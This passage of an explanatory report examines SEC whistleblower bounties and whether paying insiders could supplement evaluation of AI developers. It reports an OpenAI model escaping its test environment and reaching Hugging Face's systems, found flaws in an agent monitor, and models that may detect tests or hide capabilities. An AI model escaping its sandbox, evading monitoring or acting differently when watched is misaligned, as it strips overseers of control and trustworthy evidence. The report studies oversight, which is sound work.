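The risk of losing the award altogether is a stronger deterrent to waiting. If there is a 5% chance each month that a colleague reports the fraud or that the scheme collapses, the chance of neither happening over 18 months is about 40%. Waiting is then worth about $190,000 on average at the 10% rate, roughly half of what the employee could have received by reporting at six months. The $1 million threshold is harder to defend, since someone who finds a small fraud has nothing to lose by waiting. This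 problem is less serious because a fraud often continues while the SEC investigates.

The SEC reduced three awards for delay in FY2024 and eight in FY2025, too few to show a trend. It does not say why the whistleblowers waited, so we can't tell from the figures whether they were afraid to report or were waiting for a larger award. Investors lose money in both cases, and the SEC warns that with delay, evidence becomes harder to obtain and legal deadlines for bringing a case can pass.

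### Poor tips and frivolous claims

In 2021 the SEC received an average of 49 whistleblower tips every working day, according to *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (Platt, 2023). By FY2025 the average was about 108, or about 60 without the two people who file in bulk. Reviewing every tip takes time, but the greater risk is that a tired reader will dismiss an important one, as SEC staff more or less did with Harry Markopolos's memo about Madoff.

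The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, but this power doesn't reach someone who sends thousands of useless tips and never applies for an award. The SEC banned one person in FY2024, and Carlton Fields could not tell whether that person was one of the two serial tipsters. The pair kept filing in bulk the following year.

A ban saves some work, because staff must investigate what each claimant contributed before rejecting a claim. It also removes a person's financial reason to keep writing to the SEC, though that person can still send ordinary complaints.

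The number of useful tips has grown as well. At the end of FY2014, the whistleblower office was tracking more than 600 matters in which a tip had prompted an inquiry or gone to investigators, and by FY2021 more than 1,300. The SEC then stopped publishing this figure too, so it is impossible to tell whether useful tips have since kept pace with total tips.

### Tips written with AI

Tips from people other than the serial filers rose by about a third in FY2025, and the SEC has not explained why. Its report for that year did not mention AI, but AI could be part of the reason, since a chatbot can turn a vague suspicion into a long, professional-looking complaint in minutes. Staff can no longer rely on clumsy writing to spot weak tips quickly.

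Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that people are using AI to search public data for possible cases under the False Claims Act, which also pays whistleblowers. Experts told the publication that this has produced a flood of new complaints and exposed more companies to allegations that may be false. If they are right, the SEC has more reason to worry about the same problems, because sending it a tip is much easier than suing.

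Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another American regulator, had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes this to ordinary people using AI to file them. This is plausible, but the increase alone does not show who or what wrote the complaints. Consumers write to the Bureau to get their own problems fixed, so they have a reason to complain even without a bounty.

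AI could also improve tips. The SEC pays for original analysis of public information, and a program that reads thousands of company filings might find impossible numbers like those Markopolos found by hand. AI could also help an employee with good evidence but poor English explain it more clearly. Asking for documents, dates and names of witnesses would help staff separate genuine tips from invented ones, since AI makes tips easier to write but does not give an outsider access to a company's ledger.

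### Paying people who took part

People who helped commit a fraud often have the best evidence of it. Letting them claim a bounty also makes it harder for conspirators to trust each other, which may stop some frauds from starting. But a wrongdoer could then profit both from the fraud and from reporting it.

The SEC's rules largely prevent this for ringleaders. Suppose the SEC collects $20 million from a company, $3 million from the sales director who planned the fraud and $2 million from the finance chief who went along with it. If the sales director was the whistleblower, the SEC would exclude the director's $3 million when calculating the award. It would also exclude the company's $20 million if the company's liability was based substantially on the director's scheme. The award would then be 10% to 30% of the remaining $2 million, or at most $600,000, far less than the $3 million the director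 had to pay.

A clerk who had entered the false sales on the director's orders would do much better. The SEC could count the full $25 million, so the clerk would receive at least $2.5 million even if the SEC reduced the award because the clerk took part in the fraud. Some people will find this distasteful. The award is easier to accept if the clerk's evidence was the only way to reach the director, but the SEC would owe the clerk the same minimum even if other evidence would have been enough, provided the tip contributed significantly to the case.

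The SEC reduced three awards in FY2024 and four in FY2025 for whistleblowers who took part in or profited from the misconduct, so culpable whistleblowers seem to be a small minority of winners. Because the SEC hides the percentages, outsiders cannot check how much these people received or whether they gained overall.

### The lawyers who filter tips

In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, Platt objects that the SEC has in effect left the sorting of tips to private lawyers, whom it does not supervise. Because these lawyers tend to turn away weak cases, SEC staff may give more attention to tips from lawyers they trust, and a person who cannot find such a lawyer to represent them may struggle to get the SEC to consider their tip.

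Platt used freedom of information requests to find out which winners had lawyers and who the lawyers were. His data cover every successful whistleblower up to 2020 at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and runs a similar program. He summarises the results in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).

| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
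| Awards to people with lawyers, compared with people without | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Total money awarded to people with lawyers, compared with people without | 5 times as much | 28 times as much |
| Share of all money won by one firm's clients | one-fifth | two-thirds |

The first two rows imply that the average SEC award was about two and a half times as large for people with lawyers as for people without them. Clients of lawyers who had won before also received much larger awards than clients of first-timers. About a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of lawyers who had once worked at the agency, and Platt estimates that those lawyers could have earned as much as $70 million in fees from these awards.

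Platt's data include only winners, so these figures do not show that having a lawyer helped. The SEC does not publish how many unsuccessful tipsters had lawyers, so nobody outside the agency can compare success rates. Lawyers paid a share of the award will choose the cases with the most money at stake. Senior employees are also more likely to want anonymity, and the SEC requires anonymous tipsters to have a lawyer. Either of these factors would produce larger awards for tipsters with lawyers, even if SEC staff ignored the lawyer's name.

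Schweller and Schepis (2022), in *FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program*, gave the whistleblower lawyers' side after obtaining the same documents. They counted 64 law firms with winning clients, only 12 of which had former SEC employees, and 54 winners without a lawyer. They found no document showing favouritism. They wrote for Whistleblower Network News, and Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, represented the outlet in its request for the documents.

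Their count of firms does not refute Platt, who was writing about money, because 64 firms can win awards while one of them collects a fifth of the total. But the count does make the former officials' advantage look smaller. About 19% of the winning firms had former SEC staff, while clients of former SEC lawyers received about 25% of the money, and a few huge awards could account for that gap. The absence of incriminating documents is less reassuring, because Platt is concerned about informal contacts, and several former officials have said publicly that they keep in close touch with the SEC staff investigating their clients' employers.

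One award has made the suspicion harder to dismiss. In March 2022 the commissioners paid about $14 million to a tipster, overruling staff who had concluded that the person "was not a whistleblower within the meaning of the statute", the trade magazine Financial Advisor reported. The recipient was Carson Block, a well-known short seller, and Platt notes that his lawyer was a former SEC official with an exceptional record of winning awards. The commissioners may have had a good reason, but the SEC discloses too little about its decisions for outsiders to tell.

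Platt proposes that the SEC publish more statistics, including how people with and without lawyers fare. This would cost little and not expose any individual whistleblower. The SEC has instead published less, and Smoak describes its FY2026 report as "thin on details".

Lawyers' fees are a cost whether or not there is favouritism. A typical fee is 30% to 40% of the award plus expenses, so a whistleblower who wins $1 million may keep little more than $600,000 before tax. Platt estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries took as much as $300 million up to 2020, nearly a third of the money, though in *Going Dark(er)* he puts their share at up to a quarter. But lawyers also save the SEC work when they reject hopeless cases it would otherwise have to read.

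### What a regulator has to spend

Most of the money in the whistleblower award fund would otherwise go to the US Treasury. The claim by the advocacy group Better Markets (2025) that awards cost taxpayers nothing, because the money comes from fraudsters, is therefore only partly true. The public still gains if the SEC would not have recovered the money without the tip, but it loses if the SEC would have won the case anyway.

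The award fund also cannot pay for the staff who read tips, investigate them and decide claims, so the SEC needs a separate budget for them. Apart from awards, the law lets the SEC use the fund only for certain activities of its inspector general, which received $7,833 in FY2025.

The SEC has never published the program's budget, but its staff numbers allow a rough estimate. In 2024 about 30 people, including contractors, worked in the whistleblower office, and about 44 worked in the office that sorts incoming material. If each cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the total would be about $18.5 million a year, or 7% of what the SEC awarded in FY2024. Platt's figures suggest a similar cost per person. He calculates that $300 million would have roughly quadrupled the sorting staff over the program's first decade, which implies that the existing staff cost about $10 million a year.

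Extra effort on claims can shorten the wait for an award. The inspector general found that the average wait for a final decision fell from nearly four years before late 2019 to just over one year by 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). The backlog has since grown again.

Investigators are the largest expense, and a regulator cannot save money on them by offering bigger bounties. More tips help only if someone has time to investigate them, and in FY2025 the SEC received a record number of tips while its staff shrank. A whistleblower who risks their career to make a report that nobody investigates is worse off than if the SEC had never offered a bounty.

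## What rewards and protection exist for employees of AI developers?

An employee of an AI developer can earn an SEC award for reporting that the company misled its investors, but not simply for reporting that one of its models is dangerous. Some state laws protect employees who report dangers, and Congress is considering a bill that would do the same, but none of these measures pays for the information. The closest proposal to an AI bounty would pay for tips about smuggled computer chips.

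### When securities law applies to an AI company

The ban on securities fraud covers private companies that sell shares to venture capital funds as well as companies listed on a stock exchange. In April 2025, for example, the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company. It alleged that he told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand.

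A false statement about safety can also be fraud if a reasonable investor would care about it. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and an employee knows that managers skipped the tests for the latest one. If this became public, the company could lose customers and face lawsuits, so investors would have reason to care. The employee could send the SEC the test records and might earn an award.

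The employee would have a much weaker case if the company had only said that it took safety seriously, because courts usually treat such statements as too vague to mislead anyone. Silence about the tests usually isn't fraud either, unless it makes something else the company said misleading. An employee's chance of an award therefore depends partly on how specific the company has been with investors.

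The False Claims Act may also reward employees, because AI developers sell to the government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to San Francisco Public Press. If a developer knowingly billed the government for safety testing it had not done, an employee could bring a qui tam suit.

### What changes when Anthropic sells shares to the public

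Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the SEC. A company must file this form before offering shares to the public, and the public version has to describe the business and its main risks. Anthropic's statements about safety in that version are therefore statements to investors, and employees can compare them with what they see at work.

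The legal standard for the company also becomes stricter. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the final document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

Once the shares were on sale, Sarbanes-Oxley would also protect the company's employees. An employee who reported suspected securities fraud only to a manager, and so had no protection under Dodd-Frank, would have a federal claim if the company retaliated. Google DeepMind employees already have this protection because its parent, Alphabet, is listed.

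### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In 2024, news broke that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to sign an agreement or give up their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal research group, the agreement would have barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that employees also could not tell anyone they had signed.

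Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI.

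In July 2024 the press reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm that represented them, lists four allegations:

- The agreements banned disparagement of the company without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
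- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities rules.
- Employees had to waive whistleblower awards.

These allegations fall under SEC Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports to the agency. The whistleblowers did not have to show that any OpenAI model was unsafe or that the company had misled an investor. The fourth allegation closely resembles the SEC's case against Foot Locker.

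No SEC case against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The SEC does not normally announce when it closes an investigation, so it may still be investigating or may have dropped the matter. OpenAI had already promised to change its exit agreements before the complaint became public, so the press deserves more credit for that change than the SEC. If the SEC imposed a large enough penalty, the whistleblowers could apply for a share of it.

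### Dangers that break no law

LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model can, with a little manipulation, give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. An employee may want to tell the government, but the release may not violate any law.

Securities law does not solve this problem, because a company can meet its duty to investors by disclosing the danger. If the company plainly warns in its filing that its models could cause a catastrophe, an employee who reports the same danger to the SEC has not exposed a lie. The State of AI, a little-known news site, points out that risk warnings in a prospectus exist to tell investors they might lose money, so the rules are written as if the worst outcome were financial. It adds that a frank description of the risks by Anthropic would give plaintiffs' lawyers and short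 sellers useful material, while a mild one would contradict what one of the company's research leads has said publicly.

Employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law also risk being sued for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

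Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the risk and warned a government body. Kokotajlo wants employees to have an option between staying silent and going public: "keep your job and quietly talk to relevant regulators".

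### State and European laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Union has its AI Act. These laws treat employees quite differently. In New York and Illinois, the most useful protection comes from general whistleblower law.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
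| Main AI law | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | SB 315, in force from January 2027 | AI Act |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | Employees and contractors, under general law | Any employee, under general law | Reports must concern breaches of EU law |
| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific" | "Substantial and specific" | – |
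| Where to report it | A manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority | A supervisor or public body | A supervisor or government agency | The company or a public authority |
| Reward | None | None | None | None |

SB 53 lets any employee of a frontier developer report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can now tell the authorities if a large developer publishes misleading claims about catastrophic risks or ignores its own safety framework.

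The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is much narrower. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That phrase could include most people whose work involves safety or only a few specialists, and a court may have to decide which. The protection excludes contractors, although developers often use them to test models.

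The danger must also come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. An employee who warned that a person could direct the model to carry out a huge cyberattack would not qualify, nor would one who warned of a risk of 49 deaths. Nobody can estimate the harm from a new model that precisely, so LawAI reasonably worries that the threshold will discourage reporting.

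San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers had narrowed the bill in early September 2025, shortly before it passed. Earlier drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying wider coverage could expose trade secrets and let more people misuse the protections. But federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries already protect contractors as well as employees.

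SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the newspaper goes too far when it says reports made before any harm occurs are unprotected. It seems to have relied on the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires an injury or death.

The penalties for retaliation are also weak. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Employees can sue, and those who win can recover attorney's fees. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long disputes over what else they can recover.

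The most practical part of SB 53 may be the anonymous internal reporting channel that large developers must provide. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report and inform its directors about reports every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning.

New York's original RAISE Act had a section on retaliation that covered contractors and corporate officers as well as employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version without that section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The removal may have limited effect, because the state's general whistleblower law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A New York employee who fears that a model could kill ten people may well have better protection than one in California.

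Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's narrow definition of a covered employee. But the state's existing Whistleblower Act protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith, and SB 315 extends that protection to reports that a developer has broken the new act. Employees who suffer retaliation will probably have to rely on the older act, because SB 315 creates no right to sue. Large developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028, so employees cannot report a breach of that duty before then.

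Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The money goes into a fund run by the attorney general, and the person who reported the violation gets none of it.

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the gaps in SB 53 probably affect more people than the gaps in the other two states' laws.

The EU relies on its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to reports of AI Act violations. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI thinks would help in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. It does not require member states to pay whistleblowers.

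European employees are generally protected only if they report a breach of the law. This limits them less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Releasing a dangerous model without doing so may therefore be a violation.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a supervisor, a federal regulator or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, take the case to federal court after 180 days without a decision, and win reinstatement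 and double back pay. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights.

The bill offers no awards. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto say that Congress usually adds them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several weaknesses:

- An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had failed to respond to it appropriately. A company could point to almost any response as a defence.
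- The bill does not clearly cover staff of outside organisations that test a developer's models without being its contractors.
- It does not cover reports of violations of state law, where most of the new AI rules are.
- It does not say whether back pay includes equity, which can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay.
- It does not stop a company from retaliating through an employee's visa.

The gap for outside testers could soon affect more people. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

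In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues still described all of these as proposals on 20 August. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

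As of 4 December, Congress had three other serious proposals for regulating frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They could help whistleblowers indirectly by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so an employee who reported an unapproved release would be reporting a violation of federal law.

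Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Paying for tips about smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) argues for paying people who report such violations. Grunewald, a think tank researcher, wrote it in June 2025 in support of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner had introduced the Act that April, and it was not yet law.

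Like the SEC program, the bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and offer them confidentiality and protection from retaliation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. If it collected the maximum of $200 million for a $100 million shipment, the whistleblower would receive between $20 million and $60 million.

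Penalties would also pay for the staff who run the program, which the SEC's award fund cannot do. The bureau needs the help, since in 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Since 1996, its penalties have totaled a median of $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation. If every case in a median year had a whistleblower and the bureau paid the full 30%, about $9 million would be left. Grunewald thinks the existing penalties are enough to start the program, though its budget would depend heavily on occasional large cases.

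Collecting the penalties would be harder. Many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, with no American assets and too little money to pay a large fine, so their employees would have little reason to expect an award. Grunewald replies that some suspected violators are large companies with business in the United States. The chipmaker TSMC reportedly faced a penalty of more than $1 billion over chips that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. He estimates that an insider who reported this when TSMC had made half the chips could have earned more than $150 million.

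The program would mostly reward people who work for exporters, server manufacturers, resellers and data centres. An employee of an AI developer could benefit by reporting that the company was using smuggled chips, but not by reporting what it had trained on them.

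## Could bounties supplement formal evaluation of AI developers?

Bounties could probably supplement formal evaluation by bringing out facts about a developer's conduct that the company does not show its evaluators. They would do much less to reveal dangers that nobody at the company has noticed in its models. No current AI law pays for tips, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from comparisons with finance and car safety, and from what evaluators and employees have recently been able to tell the public.

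### What evaluators see and what employees may know

Formal evaluators usually start with the model itself, giving it tasks such as finding weaknesses in software and scoring the results. They may also attack the safeguards around it. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems.

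A test covers only the tasks its designers chose, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. For what tests don't show, evaluators depend on the reports, data and interviews the company provides.

Employees may know things that never appear in those documents. A manager might skip a test to meet a launch date, or rerun one until the model passes. A safety researcher might object to a release and be overruled, or watch colleagues soften a worrying paragraph before the evaluators read it. Like a false entry in a company's books, these are things people did, and a witness can report them without understanding exactly how dangerous the model is.

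Evaluators also share some of the weaknesses of auditors. METR, a nonprofit, took no payment from Anthropic for its largest review, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own reviewer. But Anthropic decided whether to give METR access and what it could publish. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A public company must have an auditor, but a developer can often stop inviting an evaluator whose conclusions it dislikes.

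### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and an internal survey on model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. The review is evidence that a careful outsider can find weak reasoning in a company's own documents.

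Reviewers' access varied a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

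For a separate assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

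Anthropic had given the public a lower figure in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes its statement that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the same claim at the time. The private version of the report, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

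The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

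METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The stated reason is serious, since methods for speeding up AI research could be dangerous in other hands, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

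An employee could have sent the private report to a regulator in August without asking permission, but it would have been a weak tip. The estimate was close to two but still below it, so a regulator would have struggled to prove the public statement false. The better complaint was that Anthropic had left out its own doubts. METR made that criticism within three months and did not have to prove a violation, while an SEC whistleblower can wait years for a result.

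METR could have learned more from a tip about the check that Anthropic dropped. If an employee had known that managers cancelled it to hide an embarrassing figure, then without a tip, METR would have had no easy way to find out. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

Congress could also obtain the redacted evidence without anyone risking a job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. An employee could help Congress write a more effective subpoena by telling it which documents exist.

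Anthropic was already widening evaluators' access before METR published these findings. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. If that works, employees will have less to report that METR does not already know. But Anthropic chose this arrangement voluntarily, and other companies are less likely to copy it if they have more to hide.

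### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

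The researchers disagree. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Huo (2026) also sets out both accounts in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

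OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher trying to help an evaluator might disclose something the company had good reason to protect.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could weaken formal evaluation. METR relies partly on interviews, and an employee who thinks a frank answer could get them fired will give a more careful one, so the evaluator may never notice what was left out. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

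A bounty would probably not have helped these researchers. Their dispute is about communications with outside groups, not a tip to a regulator. California's law protects reports to managers and public authorities, and METR is neither. Lawmakers could close that gap by protecting employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions truthfully. This would cost the public almost nothing and might improve evaluations more than a bounty would.

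### Flaws that nobody has noticed

Fraud is deliberate, so at least one person always knows about it, but a developer can build a dangerous model by mistake, and then there may be no one to send a tip. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company may be underestimating its models' hidden capabilities and how often they recognise tests. It adds that some kinds of misalignment that appear only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

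*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but even the employees who run those benchmarks have difficulty telling whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. The argument also applies to evaluators such as METR, where Cotra works, though Cotra was writing in a personal capacity.

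Insiders can also misjudge what they see every day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The staff's estimate does not contradict METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration in model progress, because personal productivity and model progress are different measures. But anyone relying only on the staff's impressions could have badly overestimated the acceleration. The staff also disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

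A bounty would be most useful for claims that someone can check. An accountant can usually say whether a customer exists, but an AI researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may have only a few odd transcripts and a hunch. If an employee reports that the company skipped its biological weapons test on a particular model, a regulator can ask for the test records, and evaluators can run the test themselves. The regulator would have to do new research to investigate a report that the model seems deceptive.

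### Thirty past whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) is the most direct attempt to design a whistleblower program for AI. It uses a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. About half the whistleblowers exposed private companies, and most of the others exposed governments.

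The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation and what happened. They used news reports, interviews and academic work, and left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation, or 67% if every unclear case involved it. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats.

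In at least 26 of the 30 cases (87%), the whistleblower seemed to have a moral motive. Money played a part in eight cases (27%), but only five (17% of all cases) involved the prospect of money from outside the whistleblower's organisation, which is what a bounty offers. That money could have come from a False Claims Act suit, for example. In five cases, including two of those with outside money, the whistleblower could expect a financial benefit from their own organisation, as an auditor might for finding a problem.

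Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a large share of the sanction, similar to the SEC's 10% to 30%. They suggest a higher share for AI, unless the sanctions are large enough to provide the extra incentive, because AI employees may give up very lucrative careers and a developer could gain a great deal by breaking the law. They also want the reward to stay below the sanction. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the profit.

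Their data do not support any particular percentage. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Three brought False Claims Act suits, and the fourth filed a retaliation claim, which mainly compensates for a loss. To show that 30% works better than 10%, the researchers would need people who faced different percentages, including some who chose to stay silent. Everyone in this sample spoke up and exposed something, and most became well known for it. The researchers acknowledge these limits and base the percentage on economic theory, experiments and the record of the SEC program.

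The low figure for money is not evidence against bounties either, because people seldom report for a reward that nobody is offering. With only 30 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 46% even if the lists were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, which they are not.

Some of the coding is also questionable. Beri and Baker identify Harry Markopolos as the only whistleblower whose sole motive might have been money. Yet he had told the SEC that no reward was due for exposing a Ponzi scheme, although he hoped for one if Bernard Madoff's fraud turned out to be front-running.

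The data may be more useful on trust. In 17 cases the researchers could tell whether the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report, and in 12 of those the whistleblower had. These people reported anyway, so the study cannot show how many others stayed silent because of the same doubt. It does suggest that even a generous bounty could draw few extra tips if the regulator has a poor record of acting on them.

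### Paying for reports of unsafe cars

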